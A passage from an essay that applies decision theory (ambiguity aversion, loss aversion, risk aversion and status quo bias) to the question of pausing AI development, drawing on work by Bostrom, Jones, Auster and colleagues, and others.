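The analogy between a donation and a pause is weak in some respects. The donor gives up very little, 1 compared with 100, while a pause may sacrifice a large part of what AI could bring. A failed donation wastes the money, but a failed pause can make a catastrophe more likely by leaving careless developers ahead. The developers also create the danger themselves, whereas a donor worried about an asteroid does not. Whether a pause is sufficient therefore depends on how many developers stop, and a pause that would be enough if everyone joined may achieve little if one company acts alone. Most people are also unsure whether a pause is needed and whether it would work, so ambiguity aversion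 gives them reasons both for and against pausing.

### How long an ambiguity-averse person would pause

A pause gives researchers time, so someone must also decide when it has lasted long enough. Proposed lengths differ widely. The 2023 letter proposed six months. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040.

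In *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, the economists Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022) studied a person who follows maxmin and gathers evidence before taking an irreversible action. She loses something every moment she waits. Conclusive evidence can turn up in only one of two possible states of the world, so the longer she searches without finding any, the more likely the other state becomes. One of their examples is the head of a biotech company trying to establish that a new drug works.

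Suppose that during an AI pause researchers look for proof that the next generation of systems cannot be controlled. The regulator bans those systems if the researchers find it, and otherwise ends the pause once the probability that the systems are uncontrollable falls below 10%. If the proof exists, each year of research has a 50% chance of finding it. A regulator who starts with a single probability of 40% lowers it to 25% after one year without proof, 14% after two and 8% after three, and then ends the pause.

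An ambiguity-averse regulator might start with a range of 20% to 60% for the probability that the systems are uncontrollable. She updates both ends in the same way. The lower end falls below 10% after two years, but the upper end takes four. At the start, her worst case is that the systems are probably safe and the search is a waste of time, so she plans to stop after two years. As that date approaches, her worst case becomes that the systems are uncontrollable and the researchers have just been unlucky. She then abandons her plan and continues past three years, when a regulator with a single probability would have stopped.

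If she foresees this change of mind, she may act to prevent it. Auster and colleagues found that when her range of probabilities is wide, she may stop at a random moment around the time her worst case switches, typically well before someone with a single probability would. With a modest range, she studies too long. A wider range makes her stopping time harder to predict, and if it is wide enough, she tends to search longer when there is more likely to be nothing to find. So ambiguity aversion can make a pause either too long or too short.

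The result depends on each action having a better outcome in the state that suits it, which may not be true for AI. In particular, banning controllable systems must be worse than banning uncontrollable ones. This is plausible if a needless ban leaves a country permanently behind rivals who were right to continue. But in the original running example, the pause is worth 70 whether or not AI is dangerous, and danger is always the bad state. Auster and colleagues note that in such cases an ambiguity-averse person behaves exactly like someone with a single, pessimistic probability. Her worst case is always the same, so she has no reason to abandon her plan.

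Bostrom models the same decision without ambiguity aversion. In one version, developers already have a system capable of superintelligence but do not know how dangerous it is. The probability of catastrophe could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely at first. Safety work lowers the danger, quickly in the first months and then more slowly. After each further 20% reduction, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining danger. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In most of the cases he considers, the best policy involves a short delay, often with a launch within a year or two.

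Because Bostrom's decision-maker has one probability for each level of danger, she never regrets her plan as the evidence comes in. But her average initial danger is 50% because Bostrom chose those seven values and weighted them equally, not because of evidence. An ambiguity-averse person would want to know how the best policy changes with other starting weights, and she would face the problem of inconsistent plans if she tried to satisfy all of them.

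### Rival states and uncertainty without ambiguity aversion

Uncertainty can also favour a pause when nobody dislikes ambiguity. Critics of a pause often argue that no country will stop on its own because its rivals would race ahead. For example, after an October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion in investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests the critics' argument with a game between two states. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement.

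Each state either pauses or races. If the winner of the race has paused, there is no catastrophe. If it has raced, there is a 15% chance of one, which harms both states. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs *C*. Here *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. *C* can be greater than 1, because losing control of AI may be worse than winning is good. A state that wins with probability *P* has an expected payoff of

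*P* × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *P*) × [*t*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *t*)*C*]

where *s* is the state's own safety level and *t* is its rival's. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. Racing against a rival that has paused raises the chance of winning. By how much depends on σ, which the paper describes as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. When σ is small, a slight edge almost settles the race. When it is larger, the same edge matters less.

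The effect is easy to see if the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 3). The formulas then give each state these payoffs:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.327 | 0.272 |
| It pauses, the rival races | −0.185 | 0.015 |
| Both race | −0.025 | −0.025 |

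With σ at 0.1, a state does better to match its rival's choice, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. With σ at 0.2, pausing is better whatever the rival does. More generally, for equally capable states, a mutual pause is stable when *C* is above about 1.6 if σ is 0.1, or above about 0.8 if σ is 0.2.

The states in this game know the probabilities and maximise expected value, so they face risk, not ambiguity. Uncertainty about the race helps the pause because it makes cutting corners less useful for winning. If a state followed maxmin and had no idea whether its rival would comply, it would assume the worst. With σ at 0.1, its worst-case payoff would be −0.185 from pausing and −0.025 from racing, so it would race. Aversion to ambiguity about a rival's behaviour can therefore undo the cooperation that uncertainty about the race makes possible.

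The interpretation of σ is open to question because one of the states always wins in the model, so superintelligence never turns out to be impossible. In the formulas, σ measures how little a lead in capability decides the race, not doubt about whether the race has a prize at all. Roussel and colleagues also treat the contest as a single decision by two states, with no option to continue more carefully, and they expect extra players to make a pause harder to sustain. But the game refutes the claim that pausing is always against a state's interest, because pausing is clearly the better choice in some cases.

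### Whether the danger from AI is ambiguous

The rules for ambiguity matter only if the probability of an AI catastrophe is unknown in the relevant sense. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects estimates from 0% by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, through about 50% by Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% by Yudkowsky, and does not predict which is right. Disagreement alone does not show that the odds are ambiguous, since some of these people may be wrong. A stronger reason to think they are is that there are no past cases to learn from. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers comparisons such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, and concludes that none of them tells us anything about the chance of building superintelligent AI or losing control of it.

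In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, Lohn (2026) makes a similar case and proposes an alternative to a single probability. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, the share among the sides you have seen. But you have evidence of a star on only one of the six sides, so your "Belief" is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance.

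Lohn suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against an AI catastrophe. In one study, experts concerned about AI gave an average probability of 25% for extinction by 2100, and a sceptical group gave 0.1%. An expert with strong evidence on both sides could give a figure of 25% by assigning 25% to catastrophe, 75% to no catastrophe and nothing to ignorance. An expert who assigned 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% to ignorance could give the same figure, because the ratio of evidence for to evidence against is still one to three.

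In the running example, this difference would change the choice. If the expert has no ignorance, 25% is a known probability, continuing is worth 75, and someone who follows maxmin continues. If the expert is almost entirely ignorant, the probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 99.7%, so continuing has a worst case of 0.3 and the person following maxmin pauses. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always the lower and upper limits of a probability, especially when experts conflict, but reading them that way is natural for a single expert like these.

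Choosing the range from experts' estimates is no easier. If the range runs from the sceptical group's 0.1% to the concerned group's 25%, continuing is worth at least 75, and maxmin favours it over the sure 70. If the range includes Yudkowsky's figure, the worst case for continuing is close to 0, and maxmin favours almost any pause that is sure to be worth something. The person's attitude to ambiguity is the same in both cases, so the choice depends on whose estimates she thinks belong in the range.

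Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures might lead to more aggressive policy. But his questions are about AI catastrophe, and a decision-maker would also need to ask experts on pauses how strong the evidence is that a halt would hold, and how strong the evidence is that it would not. Ignorance about this lowers the worst case of a pause, just as ignorance about AI lowers the worst case of continuing. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that any estimate of AI doom is subject to uncertainty about which outcomes are possible and about what our options would lead to, and a pause is one of those options.

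Some researchers think the probabilities are not the only unknown. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that Knightian uncertainty usually concerns events one can list. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to detect it. By contrast, nobody can list all the ways advanced AI might cause great harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) likewise describes both the scenarios and the figures within them as contested. Maxmin is hard to apply here because the worst case a person can find is only the worst one she has imagined.

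Carpenter and colleagues propose having one team write detailed scenarios of AI disasters and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost, repeating the process as new scenarios emerge. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. The proposal would make some harms less ambiguous and might reduce alarm about others that seemed implausible once described in detail. A team could write scenarios of failed pauses in the same way, though the proposal concerns harms from AI.

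### Cluelessness

In *Cluelessness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) draws a more radical conclusion from the fact that we cannot foresee all the consequences of our actions. He considers people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. To justify preferring one action to another on these grounds, he argues, they need reason to expect it to have better total consequences. But they understand those consequences too coarsely to compare them, and many possible outcomes have not even occurred to them. They should therefore treat the value of each action as a range. If one action is better under some reasonable ways of filling in the details and worse under others, concern for the total good gives no reason to prefer either.

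The running example has this structure, since the two options tie at a 30% probability of catastrophe. DiGiovanni's standard then gives no preference, while someone who follows maxmin still prefers to pause. Maxmin compares actions by reducing the range to a single number, which DiGiovanni also argues against.

*From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a response to DiGiovanni, proposes comparing the worst cases of pausing and continuing development instead. If development continues, the worst case is that companies deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the problem. If responsible developers pause, the worst case is that reckless ones build the dangerous system anyway, and that the responsible developers' held-back work is released all at once when the pause ends. The response treats these outcomes as equally severe, so its rule also ends in a tie. It suggests making each option's worst case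 less bad, for example through testing and staged release during continued development, or through agreements and safety rules during a pause. This advice is sensible, but it does not settle which option to choose before anyone knows how well those efforts will work.

Several people have replied that the consequences we cannot foresee should cancel out, because we have no idea whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that this ignorance does not make the good and bad possibilities exactly equal, and that even if they were, a new consideration would upset the balance. Others object that we have to choose something. He agrees, but says that having to choose does not give us a reason to choose one option over another. He also leaves room for other reasons, such as honesty and compassion. His argument has much less force for someone who cares mainly about her own country or the next few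 decades, because she can foresee more of the consequences that matter to her.

It is hard to say when ignorance is too severe for a person to trust her best guess. DiGiovanni accepts that people can make justified decisions about everyday matters without knowing everything, and he places the limit where a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about missing details. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear where this limit falls. Some pauses may lie beyond it and others not, since people can foresee the effects of a six-month halt to one company's training runs far better than those of a worldwide ban lasting decades.

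## Loss aversion and the point from which losses are counted

Loss aversion, like ambiguity aversion, can lead someone to give up expected value for a pause. Suppose everyone agreed that the probability of catastrophe in the running example was exactly 25%, so that continuing was worth 75 on average and pausing 70. A person could still choose the pause because she sees a catastrophe as the loss of what she has now and weighs that loss heavily. Someone equally loss-averse might choose to continue because he counts his losses from a different point.

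### Prospect theory and the loss weight

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made loss aversion part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose between gambles, which they published in 1979 and revised in 1992. A person sets a reference point and values each outcome by its distance *x* above or below it. In the 1992 version, the value function is

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 if *x* is zero or more

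*v*(*x*) = −λ × (−*x*)^0.88 if *x* is below zero

The number λ is the loss weight. Tversky and Kahneman put its median at 2.25, which later studies such as *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) still use for comparison. Someone with this weight turns down a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and costs $50 on tails, even though the average gain is $25. The exponent 0.88 makes the curve flatten with distance from the reference point, so going from a gain of $10 to one of $20 matters more than going from $110 to $120. Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which give small probabilities extra weight. The calculations below omit decision weights to isolate the effect of the loss weight.

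To measure λ, experimenters offer a series of gambles with the same possible gain and a growing possible loss, and note where a person starts to refuse. If she accepts a gain of 10 against losses of up to 5, her λ is about 10/5 = 2. The method gives no clear λ for people who switch between accepting and refusing more than once, as more than a quarter of the subjects did on each of two lists in *Noisy Certification*.

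Estimates of average loss aversion differ a good deal. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares this with two smaller reviews. A review of 33 studies of how consumers choose brands found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model, and a review of 17 studies of lotteries with gains and losses found 1.31.

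The average also depends on which gambles researchers count. The psychologists Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed the data that Brown and colleagues had collected, using only lotteries whose gains and losses were equally large and did not appear in any order. They found a loss weight of 1.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss aversion, according to *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a paper on decision biases in language models.

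Most of the earlier experiments also used students or other laboratory volunteers, and found that 70% to 90% of them were loss averse. Wang, Camerer and colleagues (2024) ran three surveys with real payments on representative samples totalling 3,000 Americans. About half were loss tolerant, meaning that they accepted gambles with a possible loss even when they would lose money on average. Loss aversion was more common among people who scored high on cognitive ability, which may explain why it is so common among students. Camerer also co-wrote the review that found a mean of 1.955, so the two results do not come from rival groups of researchers. Nobody has measured the loss weight for stakes like the end of civilisation.

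### One example, three reference points

The result of the running example depends on the reference point. The table uses a loss weight of 2.25, a 25% probability of catastrophe, and a straight-line value function, so a gain of *x* counts as *x* and a loss of *x* counts as −2.25*x*.

| Outcomes counted from | Continuing | Pausing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, life as it is today | 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 2.25 × 70 = −16.9 | 0 | Pause |
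| 100, the AI future already expected | −0.25 × 2.25 × 100 = −56.25 | −2.25 × 30 = −67.5 | Continue |
| 0, certain death | 0.75 × 100 = 75 | 70 | Continue |

A person who counts from 70 sees the pause as keeping what she has. Continuing offers her a likely gain of 30 and a less likely loss of 70, and because she gives losses extra weight, the possible loss outweighs the gain. An investor or a patient who already expects the benefits of AI may count from 100, and so see the pause as a certain loss of 30 and continuing as a good chance of losing nothing. Someone who believes that she will soon die without AI may count from 0 and see both options as gains.

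Loss aversion changes the choice only when the reference point lies between the outcomes. If the reference point is 100, every outcome is a loss or zero, so the loss weight multiplies both options' scores by 2.25 and their order stays the same. If it is 0, no outcome is a loss and the weight never applies. In both cases the person prefers continued development, because its expected value is 5 points higher.

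Loss aversion favors the pause only if the reference point lies between the best and worst outcomes, and not every point between them is enough. With these numbers, a loss-averse person prefers the pause if the reference point is anywhere from 16 to 88, and prefers continued development outside that range. As people get used to the idea that AI will bring cures and wealth, their reference point may rise past 88, and the loss aversion that once made them want a pause would then make them oppose it.

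The choice also depends on the size of the loss weight, λ. When losses are counted from 70, continuing scores 22.5 − 17.5λ, which is negative only if λ is above about 1.29. A person with Brown and colleagues' weight of 1.955 would pause. At 1.31 she would be almost indifferent, and at 1.07 she would continue, as would anyone who is loss tolerant. For someone with λ = 2.25 who counts from today's life, continuing is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is below 16%, compared with 30% for someone who maximises expected value.

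These results hold under the full value function, which is curved with an exponent of 0.88. The pause is still preferred when the reference point is 70, and continued development is preferred when it is 100 or, narrowly, 0.

The assumption that a pause has a sure payoff matters more. Suppose instead that a pause is equally likely to be worth 40 or 100, the two ends of the range used earlier. Its average is still 70, but with gains and losses counted from 70, it now scores 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 30 = −18.75, slightly worse than the −16.9 for continuing. A loss-averse person who values what she has today therefore has a reason to pause only if she thinks a pause would protect it.

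### Surgery or Russian roulette

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery to make an argument about the baseline. He is replying to critics of AI development who have compared it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for very little. Bostrom's patient has severe heart disease and only a few months to live without the operation. He also responds to the slogan that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, writing that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

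If things go wrong, the roulette player loses decades of healthy life, while the patient loses a few months. To see how much risk would be worth taking, Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He also assumes that if a launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, the average person would live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years.

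Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching gives people more years on average if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It rises again if life after a successful launch is also better. If each year is worth twice as much as a year now, the limits are 98.6% and 66.7%.

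This calculation adds up years of life without a reference point, and it counts a year lost the same as a year gained. Adding loss aversion means counting gains and losses from the 40 more years people now expect to live and multiplying the losses by 2.25. The next table shows the highest probability of extinction at which launching would still be worthwhile. The first row gives Bostrom's own limits, and each other row makes one change to the calculation.

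| | 40 years become 1,400 | 40 years become 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Average years of life | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Loss weight of 2.25, counted from 40 years | 93.8% | 18.2% |
| Curved utility, with a curvature of 0.26 | 92.8% | 25.9% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 44.2% | 15.2% |

When the prize is 1,360 extra years, loss aversion hardly matters, because a loss of 40 years is small by comparison even when weighted 2.25 times. When the prize is 20 years, loss aversion nearly halves the acceptable risk. Discounting has a larger effect in both cases. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years of life today, and a life expectancy of 40 years about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice the one people already have. The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year.

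### Risk aversion without loss aversion

Bostrom allows for caution in a different way. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them at once on tails. He explains this by risk aversion: each extra year adds less to the value of a life that is already long. He represents it with the utility function

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

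where *x* is the amount of life and γ measures how sharply the curve bends. At γ = 0 the function is a straight line. His main value is 0.26, which he takes from studies of how people trade off length of life and health. A person with this curve values 80 years at only 1.67 times as much as 40, so an even chance of 80 years or nothing is worth about 0.83 of what she has, and she refuses the flip.

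A loss-averse person also refuses the flip, because losing 40 years feels like losing 90. The two explanations lead to different choices if the person comes to see herself as already doomed and counts from zero. The flip then contains no losses, and a loss-averse person with a straight-line value function becomes indifferent to it. A risk-averse person with Bostrom's curve still refuses, because *u* depends on how long she lives, not on her reference point. His models use expected utility with this kind of risk aversion throughout. The surgery comparison matters in them because people would die without superintelligence, not because patients and healthy people feel differently about the same odds. A reader may still respond to the comparison by moving her own reference point from her current life to her expected death.

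Risk aversion also affects how long to wait. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, the danger at launch starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *r* as safety work continues. Meanwhile people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ = 1/40, which would drop to *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. Average life expectancy is highest if developers launch as soon as the danger falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

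If safety work removes 10% of the remaining danger each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the level of danger at which waiting should end is 18.6%. If the danger starts at 20%, developers should wait about eight months, and if it starts at 50%, they should wait a little over nine years. Below 18.6%, another year of safety work saves fewer lives than would be lost to ordinary causes of death in that year.

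Bostrom compares two versions of the model that differ only in whether utility is curved. In both, people discount the future at 3% a year, and life after a successful launch is twice as good as it is now.

| Danger at the start, and yearly safety progress | Best delay with straight-line utility | Best delay with γ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by 10% a year | None | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% a year | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
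| 80%, falling by 10% a year | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% a year | None | 4.4 years |

Risk aversion makes the best delay longer, in some cases turning an immediate launch into a delay of several years. But it does not make people very cautious by ordinary standards, since the risk-averse person in the second row still launches when there is about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

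### Objections to the surgery argument

Many critics objected that Bostrom counts only people now alive. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that earlier generations following the same reasoning would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and that humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse counting only living people as the whole truth about ethics, but that it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views whose parts are useful to study separately. He added that governments do far more for current citizens than for people who might exist in the distant future. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

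Another commenter tested how much the restriction matters. He took the case with a 20% danger that falls by 10% a year, where the best delay for people now alive is eight months and gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations, leaving 1,008 years, they could wait 11 years. By then the danger would have fallen to about 6%, a third of what it would be at the earlier launch. This is a serious weakness in the case for an early launch, because even someone who cares only a little about the future would want a much longer delay.

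The argument also depends on a very large gain in life expectancy. When some readers called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary and said he had chosen it to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of AI risk. He said that his fuller models, with discounting and curved utility, would not favour an immediate launch in every ordinary case even if people could live for a billion years. Others doubted that everyone would receive the treatments. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the limit on acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 77%. If only a few thousand billionaires did, the average would hardly rise, and almost no risk would be worth taking.

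Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would change if people could gain long lives without superintelligence. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most of them would live to see it. A commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he assigns numbers to nearly everything else. Bostrom answered, without giving a number, that progress in longevity medicine has been slow and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as a further reason to put any pause as late as possible.

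In the simple model, a planned delay of three years becomes a delay of two after one year, because a year of safety work has lowered the danger while the level of danger at which it is best to launch stays the same. This answers a commenter's worry that the people alive next year would run the same calculation, find the same best delay, and so put off the launch for ever. Bostrom sees a related problem outside the model. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to wait.

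In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström made a broader attack, arguing that Bostrom's caveats let him disown reckless conclusions that he chose to publish. He also objected that the models measure how long and how well people live but largely leave out what they want. He expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in order to live to 1,000. Loss aversion could not explain such a refusal, because a person with 40 years to lose and 1,360 to gain would have to weigh losses more than 3,000 times as heavily as gains to turn down a 1% risk. If Häggström's guess is right, and he offers no survey to support it, people must disbelieve the promise of a very long life, not want one, or care about things that the model omits, such as their children and the survival of humanity.

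Häggström also objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. A patient normally decides for herself whether to have an operation, but a few companies or governments would decide about superintelligence for everyone. Bostrom answered a similar comment on LessWrong by saying that the analysis can inform the decision regardless of who ought to make it, just as a patient can use a doctor's estimate of the odds. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means that the calculation cannot justify a launch that most people oppose.

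### What the 97% figure means

The sharpest exchange on the forum was about the 97% limit. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of extinction in his models could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A commenter pointed out that the model would then also favour a policy that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Most people would find that policy horrifying. But a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the other policy leaves survivors who can have children.

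Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. It is only the highest risk at which launching would still raise average life expectancy, in a model that ignores fairness and the declining value of extra years. He added that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not, even if the numbers match. The random killings would also leave some people with enormously longer lives than others, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

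The commenter accepted the clarification but thought the problem remained in the more elaborate models, where the best time to launch also comes while the danger is high. If the danger starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, for example, the best time to launch in the simple timing model is when it has fallen to 32%. Average life expectancy is then 774 years, but there is almost a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. Waiting a few more decades would bring the danger close to zero, but many people now alive would die in the meantime. The model cannot settle whether launching at 32% is right, because it gives no weight to humanity's survival beyond the lives of people alive today.

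### How much risk aversion alone decides

The economist Charles Jones studied the same kind of gamble with money as the prize. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones says openly that he made up the risk figure. Society must choose the number of years *T* to run the AI, and it gets the following expected utility:

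*e*^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀ × *e*^(*gT*))

Here *c*₀ is consumption today, *g* is the growth rate (10%) and δ is the yearly risk (1%). Utility is 0 if everyone dies.

How long to run the AI depends on how much a year of life is worth. In the United States, people behave as though a year of life were worth about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. This ratio goes up as consumption rises, because an extra dollar matters less and being alive to enjoy it matters more. The best plan is to run the AI until the ratio equals *g*/δ, which is 10 in this example, and then switch it off for good.

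How soon that happens depends on γ, the same measure of curvature that Bostrom uses, applied here to consumption.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards, compared with today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54.6 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

The growth rate and the yearly risk of extinction, 1%, are the same in every row. A society with γ = 1 accepts a total extinction risk of one in three, and a society with γ = 2 accepts one in 25. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio *g*/δ is 5, which is below today's figure of 6, so none of these societies uses the AI at all. Risk aversion can therefore affect how much danger a society accepts when the yearly risk is 1%, but it makes no difference at 2%.

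The jump between γ = 1 and γ = 2 happens because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ = 2, Jones's numbers give today's life a utility of 6, and even infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. Suppose AI offered infinite wealth at once in exchange for a single risk of extinction. With risk aversion alone, society should accept only if the risk were below 1/7, or about 14%. If society were also loss averse, with a loss weight of 2.25 and today's life as its reference point, it would weigh a loss of 6 as 13.5 against a gain of 1, and the limit would halve to about 7%.

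Jones finds one important exception, that AI might also make people live longer, because extra years of life do not lose their value as extra consumption does. If AI halved the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, and people discounted their own future at 1% a year, a life would be worth a third more. Society could then accept an extinction risk of up to 25% even if greater wealth were worth nothing to it. The possibility of longer lives explains most of the difference between Jones's cautious results and Bostrom's bold ones. The gain in Bostrom's models is mainly longer life, and his curve for life-years, with γ = 0.26, is much flatter than the curves economists commonly use for consumption.

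People would also disagree about whether to take the gamble even if they agreed about its odds. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from growth than rich people and should be more willing to take the risk. Bostrom similarly concludes that old, ill or poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young and comfortable people. Loss aversion does not cause this disagreement, which would remain even if everyone counted gains and losses from zero.

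Jones's simple model compares growth with AI to no growth, which makes AI look more attractive than it should. In an extension that Bostrom cites, Tom Houlden added ordinary growth of 2% a year whenever the AI is off. With γ just above 1, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With γ = 2, society should never switch the AI on, because it can become richer slowly without risking extinction.

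Houlden's model also lets society pause before using the AI, and the yearly danger falls for as long as the pause lasts. He first found that a pause was worthwhile only if the danger fell quickly and either utility was only gently curved or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported that his code had mistakenly settled on a local optimum instead of the best choice overall. With the corrected code, he finds that society should pause in some cases where he had originally found no reason to.

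In the extended model, a long pause can help a risk-averse society. Suppose γ is 2, the discount rate is 2%, and AI would bring growth of 30% a year. The yearly danger starts at 1% and falls by a fifth in each year of the pause. If society had to start using the AI at once, it would use it for about two and a half years. If it waited ten years first, the total value of its future would be about 2% higher, because it could use a much safer AI for longer. If the pause did not make AI safer, waiting would only postpone the benefits, however risk averse the society was.

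## Status quo bias, omission bias and who has to act

Some people would keep a pause, or keep developing AI, simply because that is what is already happening. Loss aversion can cause this status quo bias, since people often measure losses against what they already have, but experiments have also found the bias where nothing looked like a gain or a loss. The bias matters for AI because a company, a legislature and a licensing agency can face the same two options but have a different status quo.

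### Experiments on status quo bias

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one question, students divided a highway safety budget between safer cars and safer roads. Some chose from a plain list of four splits. Others read that one of the four was the current split, which they could keep or change. Five of the 28 students with the plain list (18%) chose to spend 70% on cars and 30% on roads. When that was the current split, 25 of 48 (52%) chose it, and when a different split was current, 13 of 80 (16%) did.

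This was one of the largest effects, but most of the others went the same way. Counting each option once for every list it appeared in, there were 66 cases. In 46 of them, students chose the option most often when it was the status quo, less often from a plain list, and least often when something else was the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted two formulas to the results. If *N* is the share of people who choose an option from a plain list, then

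share when it is the status quo = 17% + 0.83 × *N*

share when something else is the status quo = 0.83 × *N*

Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrated their formulas for status quo bias with an election between two equally popular candidates, which the incumbent would win by 59% to 41%, though they called the example a metaphor. By the same formulas, a pause that 40% of people would pick from a neutral list would win a bare majority if it were already in force, but only 33% if development were already under way. The formulas come from unpaid answers to questions about topics such as budgets and car colours. The bias was weaker when students had a strong preference, so committed campaigners on either side of the AI debate would probably shift less.

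In another question, students chose a quantity instead of picking from a list. They played a water commissioner dividing water between a town and its farmers during a drought. When the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet, they gave it 153,000 on average. They gave it 183,000 when he had given it 200,000, and 200,000 when he had given it 300,000. Students moved a long way from the old figure, but it still affected their answers. If people treat the speed of AI progress in the same way, those who think it too fast may still name a speed close to the current one.

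Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real decisions. In 1980, 62% of the Harvard University employees with a health plan had chosen Blue Cross/Blue Shield. Plans that employees liked better then gained share. By 1986, 12% of recently enrolled employees aged 32 to 41 were in the Blue Cross plan, compared with 33% of employees of the same age who had enrolled before 1980. About 3% of employees switched plans in a typical year. Some of those who stayed may sensibly have wanted to keep their doctors, so the gap between earlier and recent enrollees probably overstates the bias.

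Xiao, Piara and colleagues (*Revisiting the status quo bias*, 2021) repeated four of the questions with two groups of Americans recruited online, of 311 and 316 people. They judged the original experiment too small to measure the effects precisely. The bias appeared again in the safety budget, in a choice between college jobs and, less strongly, in a choice between investments. In the budget question, the odds of choosing a split were at least 2.4 times as high when it was the current one as when another was. A question about the colour of a new car showed little or no bias, although the students in the original experiment had shown it for every colour.

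### Good reasons to keep things as they are

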